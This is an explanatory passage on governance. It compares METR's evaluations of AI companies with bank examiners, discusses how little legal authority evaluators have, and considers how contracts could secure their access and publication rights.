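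METR has said that it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful accountability. It has also warned people not to assume that it officially oversees AI companies and would alert the public to anything alarming. Its reviews are still audits in the broad sense, because METR compares a company's claims with evidence and reaches a judgement. They don't certify that the company is safe, and METR wrote that its four-company pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

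Amodei compares these evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, which may lead people to expect more of them. Both groups work on site and see internal records. The evaluators may also come to defer to the people they examine, a weakness that some resident bank examiners described.

The comparison with bank examiners fails on legal power, because METR has no similar authority over Anthropic. A US bank can't send a government examiner away. Federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. Gyges exaggerates in writing that bank regulators send employees to prison, since regulators must refer suspected crimes to prosecutors.

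METR's main power is to publish, which bank examiners normally can't do because their reports are confidential. A bad report can alert customers, legislators and the company's own staff. The threat of publication is much weaker if the company can remove the evidence or end the arrangement before the evaluator finishes.

A contract could close some of this gap without a new law by setting a minimum term and a notice period, and by requiring the company to explain publicly if it ended the evaluator's access early. It could also let the evaluator publish what it had found up to that point. Only a government could compel a company to admit an evaluator or order it to fix the problems the evaluator finds.
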